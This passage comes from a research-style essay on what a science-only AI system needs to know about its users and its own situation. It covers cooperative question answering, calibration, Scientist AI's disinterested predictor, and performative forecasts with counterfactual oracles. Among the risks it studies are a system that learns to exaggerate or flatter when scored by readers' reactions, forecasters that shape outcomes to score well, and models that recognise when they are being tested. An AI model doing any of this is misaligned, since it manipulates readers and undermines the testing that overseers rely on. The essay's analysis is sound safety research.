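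This method needs much of the knowledge that a science-only design tries to exclude. Allen and Perrault's list of components begins with a model of the other person's beliefs and plans, including that person's model of the program's beliefs, and so on. In a train station, much of this can be general knowledge of travellers, since someone at an information booth probably wants to catch or meet a train. People who ask for a solubility have far more varied plans. Still, a chemist who asks for the solubility at 25 °C and then at 80 °C may well be planning to purify the compound by dissolving it hot and letting it crystallise as it cools. A system that knew this procedure could volunteer that the compound breaks down at 70 °C, drawing on chemistry and the chemist's two questions, with very little psychology.

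Jerrold Kaplan's program CO-OP has no model of the person asking. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), Kaplan complains that most question-answering programs "stonewall", giving correct but very narrow replies. He imagines a user who asks which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and is told no, then asks how many passed and is told none. The user finally asks whether anyone taught the course that spring, and learns that nobody did.

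Kaplan's remedy depends on what he calls a presumption, a proposition that follows from every direct answer to a question except one. "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?" presumes that some departments sell knives. Someone who believed otherwise would already know that the answer was "none" and would have no reason to ask. We can therefore infer from the question alone that whoever asked it believes some departments sell knives.

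CO-OP turns each question into a diagram of the sets it mentions and the links between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" contains four sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the search finds nothing, the program runs each connected part of the diagram as a smaller search, nine in this case. If the database has no linguistics courses, CO-OP reports that it has no record of any, instead of replying that no students failed them. When several parts fail, it reports the smallest failure. The checks need only the wording of the question and the database, so they work on a different database without changes.

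Kaplan demonstrates CO-OP on a working database from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, using an invented department head who is seeking research money. When she asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replies that it has no record of any projects in mass storage. She later asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The answer is again nothing, but CO-OP finds no false presumption in the question, so it offers to list everything NASA Headquarters sponsors. This is a reasonable guess at what might help her, and it requires no theory of her motives.

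A science-only system could use the same method when someone asks which crystal form of a compound dissolves fastest and the compound has only one known form. But CO-OP checks presumptions only after a search returns nothing. The chemist's question about solubility has an answer, so CO-OP would return the number without checking whether the compound decomposes. The wording of a question like this doesn't include presumptions about what the questioner can safely do with the answer, so designers would have to attach them to the data, for example by storing each solubility with the conditions under which a solution stays stable.

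### The case against modelling the user

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues in *Realism about user modelling* (1989) that a system should concentrate on the facts about a person that bear on the decision it was built to make, because evidence about everything else is too weak. She calls these facts "decision properties". In a program that calculates welfare benefits, a claimant's disability is a decision property, while her honesty and religion are not. Sparck Jones was disagreeing with the many researchers who, by the late 1980s, assumed that a richer model of the user would always make for better answers.

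Sparck Jones's examples show how weak the evidence about a user's character or motives can be. An 89-year-old claimant reports her pension through a clerk, down to the last threepence. The program might conclude that she is honest, but she might just have a passion for accuracy. In another example, a travel agency customer asks whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. A reply based on the wrong motive would seem odd, and if he has no particular motive, asking about it would only irritate him. Sparck Jones recommends listing the trains with their times, types and costs, so that the customer can "apply his own model of himself".

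A second paper by Sparck Jones (1989), *Tailoring output to the user*, goes further and calls elaborate user models unnecessary. For example, a gardener in western Scotland asks whether peonies and ranunculus need a lot of watering. He may dislike watering, be unable to afford the water, or be unable to carry heavy cans. A system could guess which of these applies and tailor its reply. Or it could tell him that the plants need water only in very dry weather, that such weather is rare in western Scotland, and that even then a modest sprinkle each day is enough. This reply addresses all three worries in no more than a couple of sentences.

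She applies the same reasoning to questions that the system asks. When a factory operator reports that a packing machine is running slowly, the system could ask how much slower than normal it is, but then it needs information about whether this operator is a good judge. If it asks how often boxes are coming off the machine, anyone can give it a measurement. In scientific work, a system can often ask for a measurement instead of a judgment in this way.

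Sparck Jones invented all these examples and tested none of them on users. Her argument that programs get only weak evidence about their users is also less convincing now, since a current language model can extract much more from a long conversation than any program of the 1980s could. But her argument that "fancy modelling chasing the real person is unnecessary" doesn't depend on the evidence being weak. She points out that shop staff serve customers well while thinking about little beyond what the customer says and what the sale requires.

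The argument depends on the full answer being short. An answer that covers three possible worries about watering fits into a couple of sentences, but one that covers a compound with dozens of uses could take pages. She also makes exceptions. A system that gives advice about the user, such as a diet adviser, has to model that user. A science-only system would meet this case if someone asked for a safe dose of a drug, though it could ask for the patient's weight and kidney function as it would for any other input. Searching for scientific literature is another hard case. In her sample dialogue, the system asks what the literature is for, as Taylor's librarians did, and learns that the user is a student with a geography project.

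By her standard, the manufacturer's concern with purity is a decision property. It affects which figure is right for the job, and the system can ask about it directly. The system can do without information about how anxious he is or how much he trusts computers.

### What people and language models add

In two studies of replies to yes-or-no questions, *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) found that people choose what to add by its relevance to the questioner's goals, and that they adjust these additions to the situation in which the question is asked. If a customer asks whether a bar has iced tea and it doesn't, "no" is a complete answer, but a good bartender might mention the iced coffee and would probably not mention the wine. Most of the language models tested did not make this adjustment and tended to add irrelevant information.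 These models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Robert Hawkins and colleagues have turned this behaviour into a formal model, which *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) sets out in detail. It builds up in stages. The simplest respondent gives only literal answers, in these experiments "yes" or "no". A questioner with a decision to make chooses the question whose literal answers would help most with it, after subtracting the effort of asking. A more sophisticated respondent then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the question to the decision, just as a listener can work back from words to a reading. Finally this respondent scores each possible reply by how much it would help, averaged over the decisions the questioner might face:

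score of a reply = Σ P(decision | question) × (value of the decision after the reply) − cost of the reply

In Hawkins and colleagues' model, the respondent is more likely to give a reply with a higher score, but doesn't always pick the best one. Otherwise, the scoring follows the same logic as the rule for including a fact, and improves on it by taking the question into account. The rule used the share of all people who have a certain use for the answer, whereas the respondent revises these shares based on what was asked. Someone who asks for iced tea is more likely than the average customer to want a cold drink without alcohol, so it becomes more useful to mention the iced coffee than it would be for the average customer, and less useful to mention the wine.

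The bartender can choose a substitute without knowing the individual customer, as could the participants who tended a bar in *Act or Clarify?*. A system could do the same for a chemist who asks whether it has a compound's solubility in ethanol. If it doesn't, the solubility in methanol is a better offer than the melting point, because methanol is the closest substitute for ethanol for most of a chemist's uses. Making that choice mostly requires knowledge of solvents.

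Designers may not be able to leave the whole judgement to a language model. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, the 2026 paper that restates Grice's maxims, uses language models to judge whether a speaker's answer satisfies each maxim. The researchers noticed while developing the prompt that results depended on its exact wording. For instance, asking whether an assumption was in doubt, rather than whether it was true, affected whether a model's reasoning agreed with its final verdict. They suggest that reliable judgements may need more elaborate methods than a single prompt without examples. They inspected outputs by hand and don't give an error rate, so it is unclear how large the problem is. But a system that asked a language model whether an answer was "no more informative than is required by the context" might include or drop the decomposition warning depending on the wording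 of the check. Explicit estimates of uses and losses would at least let a chemist see why a warning was missing and correct the estimate that caused the omission.

### Whether a display needs a model of its reader

In 2012 two writers on AI risk disagreed about whether a system can present its results without modelling the person who reads them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. In his account, an agent calculates which action would best serve a goal and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but summarises the result in an easy-to-use form and leaves the user to act on it or ignore it. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans routes far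 better than he can. He counts the display as part of the software, and he denies that the whole package has a "utility" that it tries to maximise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he calls such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He argues that the summary is the hard part. A plan for curing a disease has vastly more consequences than a route across town, and a system can show its users only a few of them. To choose the ones they would want to know about, it needs a model of what they care about. Choosing words for their effect on a reader is also hard to distinguish from manipulating the reader.

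The evidence from question answering supports Karnofsky where people already know which facts matter. Google Maps shows every driver the time and distance. CO-OP corrected false presumptions without any model of the user, and Sparck Jones's gardener got a good answer from a system that made no guess about his motives. Chemists have a similar convention, the safety data sheet, which has the same 16 sections for every substance and reader. One section covers stability, so a system that filled in the sheet would report, without considering the reader, that the compound decomposes.

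Yet somebody had to choose the safety data sheet's sections, knowing that people mind explosions more than changes of colour, just as the designers of Google Maps knew that drivers care about time. The 40 points in the worked example are also an estimate of how much people would mind losing an experiment. So Yudkowsky's side is right that choosing what to report requires knowing what people value. That knowledge can be about people in general, though, and designers can write much of it down in advance.

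A written list works less well for a plan unlike any that people have tried. Suppose a system proposes a new way to make the compound, and one step produces an unstudied substance that interferes with the sense of smell for a month. No standard heading covers this, so a system that reported only the standard items would leave it out, and a chemist wouldn't think to ask about it. To include it, the system would need a fairly broad model of human concerns, though still not a model of this particular chemist.

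The risk of manipulation depends on how the system calculates the gain from stating a fact. It could work out the best action for someone who knew the fact, which requires knowledge of chemistry and of the consequences of each action. Or it could predict what this reader will do after reading a given sentence. Suppose a plain warning about decomposition leads 80% of the readers who need it to make a fresh solution, and an exaggerated one leads 95% to do so. With 40 points at stake, a system that scores sentences by predicted behaviour gives the plain warning 32 and the exaggerated one 38, so it exaggerates, even though nobody gave it the goal of deceiving people. If its designers scored it by the reader's satisfaction instead, the same procedure would favour flattering answers.

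Van Rooy's account of relevance allows both calculations. *Relevance of Communicative acts* starts from the premise that people speak "because we want to influence each other's behavior". But his measure of an answer's value needs only the payoffs of the available actions, so a system can compute it without predicting how anyone will react to the wording.

A science-only system could therefore choose which facts to include by considering what a competent reader should do with them. The 20% of questioners who ignore the plain warning would still lose 40 points each when it matters. If it matters in 5% of uses, the average loss across all questioners is 0.4 points. Designers could reduce this loss by testing several accurate wordings on volunteers and giving everybody the clearest one.

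## What the system has to know about its own situation

A chemist who gets a solubility figure from the system may then ask how confident the system is in it, whether it is still the best available, or what she should measure next. These questions are partly about the system or the laboratory where she uses it. A system that had learned only chemistry couldn't answer them unaided, but people can supply much of the missing information with the question.

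### Dates, tools and equipment

The answer to "What is the current best estimate of this compound's solubility?" depends on when it is asked. A system may treat the date its training data end as the present. To prevent this, software can add the current date to each question, and developers can record when the training data end. The system can then reply that 2 milligrams per millilitre was the best estimate in June 2026 and that its data do not cover the four months since.

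The system can't tell from the two dates whether anybody corrected the figure during those four months. If chemists substantially corrected 3% of published solubilities each year (an invented rate), the chance of such a correction in four months would be about 1%. The system can report that risk, but only a search of the newer literature would find any correction.

To give this reply, the system needs the date but no notion of itself. Once it has the date, it only has to work out what the literature up to then supports. The Scientist AI design is well suited to such questions because its training data must record who made each claim, where and when (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*).

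"Can you compute this?" is a question about the system's tools. One accurate method for calculating a molecule's energy takes time proportional to the seventh power of the molecule's size. If 20 atoms take an hour, 40 atoms take 2⁷ or 128 hours, so a system given a 24-hour limit can work out that the answer is no. But there is no such formula for predicting whether a neural network can prove a particular theorem. The system could try for a fixed time and report whether it succeeded, which uses computing time but requires no self-knowledge.

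"What should we measure next?" depends on the laboratory. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that Scientist AI choose experiments by their expected information gain, meaning how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. The system would repeatedly pick a possible experiment, pick a theory according to its probability, and simulate a result as if that theory were true. From many such cases, a neural network would learn to estimate the gain from any experiment, and people would carry out the promising ones. The gain is

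expected gain = H(theories) − Σ P(result) × H(theories, given the result)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for two equally probable theories.

Suppose the chemist's solution contains less of the compound on its second day. Either the compound has turned into a less soluble crystal form or it is decomposing, and the two explanations are equally probable. X-ray diffraction would show which is right, providing 1 bit of information. A melting-point test that indicated the right explanation 80% of the time would provide only 0.28 bits. A system that knew nothing about the laboratory would recommend diffraction even to a chemist who had no diffractometer. With an equipment list, it could suggest three melting-point tests instead, which would provide about 0.59 bits if their errors were independent.

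An equipment list probably won't mention that the melting-point apparatus reads high on humid days, or that the only person who can run the diffractometer is on leave. The system can avoid much of this problem by listing several experiments, with the gain, time and equipment for each, so that the chemist can choose for herself.

Self-knowledge is harder to replace when the chemist asks whether new evidence confirms the system's earlier answer. Suppose the system gave a solubility of 2 milligrams per millilitre, and three papers now report the same figure. Suppose also that an independent paper is five times as likely to report that figure if it is right as if it is wrong. If the odds start even and all three papers are independent, the odds rise to 125 to 1, a probability above 99%. If two of the papers copied the figure from the system, only the third counts as evidence, and the probability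 is about 83%. A system that couldn't recognise its own earlier output would count the copies too and become more confident than it should. The source labels in Scientist AI's data could prevent this, but only if the people who copied the figure said where they found it.

### Calibration and self-knowledge

A system is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability:

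P(statement is true | system gives it probability p) = p

Anyone with a long list of a system's outputs and the correct answers can check its calibration, but the result doesn't show whether the system has a model of itself. A printed card that reads "30% chance of rain" is perfectly calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days. A language model might correctly name its developer and release date, yet be wrong on half of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence.

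Developers can use a table of the system's errors to answer "How sure are you?" Suppose they check 1,000 predictions to which the system gave a probability of 90% and find that 800 were correct. Software can then display 80% whenever the system gives 90%, and the system doesn't need access to the table.

The table hides differences between kinds of molecules, though. The 800 correct predictions might include 95% of those for small, rigid molecules, which made up two-thirds of the sample, but only 50% of those for large, flexible ones. The displayed 80% would then be too low for the first group and far too high for the second. Developers could give each group its own row, or train the system to be less confident about flexible molecules. Both remedies use knowledge of chemistry and of past errors, but neither helps with a molecule unlike any the developers have checked.

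The Scientist AI proposal treats the problem differently because its predictor has a precise target. The predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have given a fixed body of data and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data). The system can be unsure because the evidence is weak or because its neural network has approximated the posterior badly.

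The data and the prior determine the posterior, so "The posterior probability of this statement is between 60% and 80%" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system can in principle assess it like any other claim. If the network's error is at most 5 percentage points, an output between 65% and 75% guarantees that the claim is true. "How sure are you?" then becomes largely a question about evidence. But somebody still has to know that the error is at most 5 points, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

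They also define a standard called epistemic caution. At one setting, a system fails it by assigning a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or by making the corresponding mistake near zero. Assuming that the network approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask, they prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The posterior can still be wrong. If every laboratory had measured contaminated samples, a cautious system could be confidently mistaken, and an error table based on those measurements wouldn't reveal the mistake.

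In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio said the system would attach a confidence interval to each probability and could reject questions for which it knew its answer was unreliable. He added that he has a method for training these estimates, though the mathematical guarantees don't formally depend on them. Such estimates are a limited form of self-knowledge, because they indicate how far off an answer may be but not where the system is running or who will read the answer.

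### Measurements of situational awareness

Researchers have measured broader self-knowledge mainly in general language models. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) contains more than 13,000 questions. Some test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell an internal test from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

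Those models are now outdated, so their scores matter less here than two patterns in the results. General knowledge only partly predicted how well a model did, and models trained as assistants outscored versions without that training. This suggests that a system could know a lot of science without knowing much about itself, especially if it wasn't trained as an assistant.

Later research has concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. So a developer can't assume that a system with little awareness early in training will still have little at the end.

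A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from an evaluation and one from real use, the probe at the best layer of each model would rank the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the result doesn't show that they use it, and the probe may partly be responding to differences in style.

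Such awareness already affects safety testing. According to the same paper, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently said it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) contains transcripts of the evaluations that developers currently report in their system cards, along with transcripts from a range of real deployments. Researchers can use it to compare how reliably different models tell the two apart and how easily models recognise different tests. The benchmark calibrates its probe for each model and adjusts for differences in what generated the transcripts. Without the second adjustment, a model could score well by recognising a style of writing instead of a test.

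General language models are an imperfect guide to a science-only system because they are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including descriptions of benchmarks and safety tests. A program trained only on protein structures has no obvious way to learn that tests exist. But a system trained on the whole scientific literature would also be trained on computer science, unless its designers removed the papers about AI. An existing language model fine-tuned on scientific problems would probably also keep much of what it had learned about itself. Bengio's group plans to fine-tune existing models in the short term and to train the full Scientist AI from scratch later.

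Even a system with no concept of a test could learn to treat tests differently, partly because of the fields supplied in place of self-knowledge. Suppose 5% of all questions are tests, and developers leave the equipment list out of 90% of tests, while 10% of real questions arrive without one. The probability that a question without a list is a test is then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. Developers can avoid giving this clue by filling in the same fields, with equally realistic values, in tests and in real use.

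### How the Scientist AI position changed

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI as having "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals. They reasoned that an agent learns its place in the world from observations and tracks it in a lasting memory. Scientist AI would have no such memory and would start afresh with every question. A hidden agent might still infer its situation from the wording of a question, so they suggested leaving the AI out of the question. Where that wasn't possible, the question should stipulate that the AI's output had no effect on the world.

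The 2026 design keeps the fresh start but lets the predictor reason about the system's own released answers. For each question, a set of variables represents the answer the system releases, or its decision to release none. The predictor must learn to forecast what would follow from each possible release, including cases where the answer changes what it describes. To teach this, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the training data.

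With this design, the chemist's employer could ask how likely the company is to abandon the compound if the system reports a solubility of 2 milligrams per millilitre, and how likely if it declines to answer. Under the 2025 safeguards, questions to the predictor would normally have left out the effect of the system's response on the company's decision.

The 2026 safety argument relies on a rule that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people receive its answers. Developers may add later observations to the data for a future run, but only as ordinary evidence. Under this rule, the predictor may forecast that one answer would lead the company to abandon the compound and another would not, but training never gives it a reason to prefer either result. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested".

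Some common ways of improving a product would break this rule. A company couldn't choose which version to keep based on how many customers its answers brought back, or even on how few errors it made after release. The company could still show chemists a table of errors from real use, as long as it didn't use the table to choose between versions.

Bengio and colleagues support the argument with a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

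P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by their distance from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards causing the harm. But nobody can compute either number directly, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify from outside that a training process meets the formal version of their rule. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

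Bengio said in the same interview that his earlier explanations of the project "could have been better". Wiblin recorded the interview in April 2026, three months before the date on the new paper. Bengio was answering a question about agency, and he explained that he had concentrated on predictors without goals, while the wider plan was to use the same principles to build an agent. His remark therefore doesn't show whether his view of situational awareness had changed.

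The two papers are better evidence, and they suggest that the safety argument largely clarifies the original design. In 2025 Bengio's group already discussed self-fulfilling predictions and wanted a training objective that didn't depend on events in the real world. They also proposed that a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the first copy's answer might cause harm. The second copy could hardly judge that without forecasting the answer's effects, so the original design never depended entirely on ignorance.

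The 2026 design, however, relaxes the limits on what the predictor may know. The predictor still lacks situational awareness if that requires a lasting memory of one's place in the world. But it now has to learn about effects of its output that the earlier safeguards would have kept out of its questions, so it needs some situational awareness if the term includes knowing those effects.

The predictor could still learn all this, and forecast what follows from a released answer, without representing itself as the source. Similarly, an economist can forecast how a market will react to a published report without knowing that she wrote it. A capable predictor might still infer that it is the source, since the released answers would usually match its own outputs. The 2026 design doesn't depend on preventing this, because the rule against rewarding consequences applies whether or not the predictor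 knows that the answers are its own.

A component that only calculates solubilities doesn't need such forecasts, and its designers could still follow the 2025 advice and leave the AI out of its questions. A component that decides whether to release an answer needs them to judge the harm a release might do. In the 2026 design, this second component can also receive a history of earlier questions, so it may learn about its situation even though the predictor retains nothing.

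## When the answer changes what it describes

A compound melts at the same temperature whatever figure the system reports. The chemist may change her plans after reading an answer, for example by using 5 millilitres of water instead of 2, but this doesn't alter the compound's solubility. Answers to most questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics don't affect what they describe, but an epidemic forecast may. If a health ministry publishes a high probability that the hospitals will fill up, people may stay at home, and the hospitals may then not fill up. An answer is performative if people's response to it changes the probability of what it describes.

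Two questions about the same subject can differ in whether their answers are performative. No announcement can change how strong an alloy is, but a forecast of whether airlines will be using it by 2035 could affect the outcome, because manufacturers may read the forecast. The effect also depends on who reads the answer. An epidemic forecast that a student requests as an exercise has no effect on the epidemic, but if a ministry publishes the same forecast, it may have a large effect.

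Some performative questions still have an answer that stays correct after it is announced. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these questions "top answer preserving". Suppose a ministry asks which region will have the most cases of a disease. Without an announcement, region A would have 900 cases and region B 500, and naming a region leads its residents to take precautions that prevent 200 cases. The system can safely name A, which will still have 700. If B were heading for 800 cases, naming either region would push it below the other, and no answer would be right. In the original case, the system needs only a rough upper limit on the reaction, because A stays ahead as long as naming it prevents fewer than 400 cases.

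### The reaction function

For a forecast, the reaction function f(p) gives the probability of the event once people have read the answer p. It combines how people respond with what each response leads to:

f(p) = Σ P(response | p announced) × P(event | response)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak has a 60% chance of filling a region's hospitals if people carry on as usual and a 20% chance if they take precautions. Without a forecast they carry on as usual. With one, the probability that they take precautions equals the announced probability. Then

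f(p) = (1 − p) × 0.6 + p × 0.2 = 0.6 − 0.4p

A forecast that nobody reads should be 0.6. If the ministry announces 0.6, the probability falls to 0.36, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. Announcing 0.36 doesn't work either, because people then worry less and the probability rises to about 0.46. If f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p is the probability after p is announced, an answer that remains true after its announcement must satisfy p = f(p). Such an answer is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, and here it is p ≈ 0.43.

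The epidemic forecast is self-defeating, but forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the chemist's employer asks how likely its new compound is to reach a clinical trial within five years. The probability is 0.2 without new investment and 0.7 with it. Nobody invests without a forecast, but investors who read a forecast of p put money in with probability p. Announcing p therefore makes the probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.2 raises it to 0.3, and announcing 0.3 raises it to 0.35. If the company kept correcting its forecast, it would approach 0.4, which is self-consistent because f(0.4) = 0.4.

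Economists and philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether public predictions of social events could be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction function f, which gives the outcome for each published forecast, is continuous (has no jumps). For a single probability, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so a continuous graph of f must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

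If people act on a forecast only when it reaches a threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose officials start a vaccination campaign only if the forecast chance of full hospitals is 50% or more, and the campaign cuts that chance from 60% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 60% chance, and any other forecast leads to a 20% chance.

A question can also have several self-consistent answers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the reaction function the paper uses, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. The 60% forecast is unstable, however. A forecast of 70% leads to a probability of about 72%, and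 repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the resulting probability would raise it to 90%. The same process would lower a forecast of 50% to 10%.

Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them. The paper also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. In the newspaper example, a 90% forecast would be perfectly accurate but might ruin the bank.

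### What happens when a system is rewarded for accuracy

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest forecast as long as the forecast can't affect the event. One such rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when a forecaster knows the reaction function. The forecast with the best expected score is then usually not self-consistent, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists.

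The compound shows how badly this can go. The expected penalty for announcing p is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0. A system trained to minimise it would announce that the compound has no chance, although the probability after that announcement is 20%. Its expected penalty would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast of 40%. The forecast of no chance scores better because it deters investors, which makes the result easier to predict. In the epidemic example the error is small, because the same rule favours a forecast of about 44%, after which the true probability is about 42%. But errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, which used simple invented reaction functions.

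Choosing between self-consistent forecasts can go wrong in the same way. The 10% and 90% forecasts for the bank run have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so judging a system on squared error alone does not reward it for choosing the 10% forecast, which makes a run much less likely.

A system kept ignorant of its readers cannot plan such effects, but it can still cause them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) warns that advice from an AI without situational awareness could become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, developers might retrain the system on the results of its earlier forecasts for compounds like the chemist's. Its forecasts would climb from 20% towards 40%, and it could not tell that investors' reactions were the cause.

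### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" avoids the reaction function. With some small probability, software hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward, and the software shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, influencing readers cannot increase its reward. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer is erased, which gives 60% for the epidemic and 20% for the compound.

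Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If users read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and users read the forecast, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on the forecasts that people read, because those companies earned 30% more than the correct counterfactual forecast. The self-consistent forecast for the company in the example was 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

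The erasures are inconvenient in practice. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even when the answer has been erased, because the answer is scored against the result. Users also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the software erased one forecast in a hundred, a ministry would face one outbreak in a hundred without any forecast, and the system would learn only from that one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's model of the world. Nobody then has to withhold a real answer, but the forecast depends on how well the model represents a world without that answer.

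A counterfactual oracle doesn't need to model how readers will react to its answer, but it still has to model people's behaviour when that is part of the subject. An epidemic forecast, for instance, depends on whether people stay at home when their neighbours fall ill.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone who reads it knows this is false. The objection is strong for an investor who wants to know the compound's real prospects. She reads that the probability is 20%, but it rises to 30% once she and the other investors have read the answer.

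It is weaker for the health ministry. The ministry wants to know what will happen if nobody reacts, because that is its reason for acting, and it would be glad to see the forecast fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where people want self-defeating predictions. The answer should still state its condition, as in "60% if nobody acts on this forecast", so that it remains true after people have acted. A bare "60%" will look like a mistake if the hospitals cope.

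### Treating the release as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach in their 2026 design for Scientist AI. Its predictor computes f by estimating the probability of the event if somebody sets the released answer to a given number.

A published forecast of 90% affects what people do, but it is also a sign that the forecaster has seen alarming data. If the predictor treated a hypothetical 90% forecast as evidence of such data, it would infer that infections were already widespread merely from considering that forecast. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the release as an intervention, as if somebody had set the number from outside. A hypothetical answer can then change the predictor's estimates of what will follow, but not of what has already happened.

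A released answer q should satisfy

q = P(event | question, somebody sets the released answer to q)

The predictor only supplies the probabilities. Separate code, which people can inspect, finds the numbers that satisfy the condition and decides which to release. It would release 43% for the epidemic and 40% for the compound, because each is the only self-consistent answer. If several answers are self-consistent, the code chooses among them by written, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the bank example, it would release 10%. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can choose the number with the smallest gap between the announced probability and the resulting one.

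These criteria can conflict. In the vaccination example, the gap is smallest for a forecast just under 50%, which leads to a probability of 60% and misses by slightly more than 10 percentage points. A forecast of 50% misses by 30. Code that minimised the gap would therefore announce 49%, the officials would not start the campaign, and the hospitals would probably fill up. Code that minimised harm would announce at least 50%, and the probability would fall to 20%. An audit can show which criterion the code applied, but people still have to decide which takes priority.

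To choose an answer this way, the predictor needs to know how readers would react to every number the code might release. It may also need to know what they believe about the code. If depositors learn that the newspaper always publishes the most reassuring self-consistent forecast, they may stop finding its forecasts reassuring. That would change f, so neither the predictor nor the code could treat the readers' reaction as fixed.

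### Reporting every answer that could hold

Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He worries about the choice among self-consistent answers. He calls any rule for making that choice "a lever" that the oracle "could learn to pull". For instance, the oracle might come to favour answers that make the world easier to predict.

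His main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much funding the company gets and how hard everyone works. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that probability correct. Announcing 0.8 does too, but only precariously. The oracle therefore has to choose among these numbers on grounds that the founder's question doesn't supply, and its choice helps decide the company's future.

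Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the probability that results from announcing the set fall inside it is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass this test, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 also always passes, but it is useless.

He therefore imposes a stronger condition. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, and the result must still lie in the set. The set must also contain nothing except these results. If C is the reported set and f(C′) is the probability of the event when people act on a smaller set C′, the condition is

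C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

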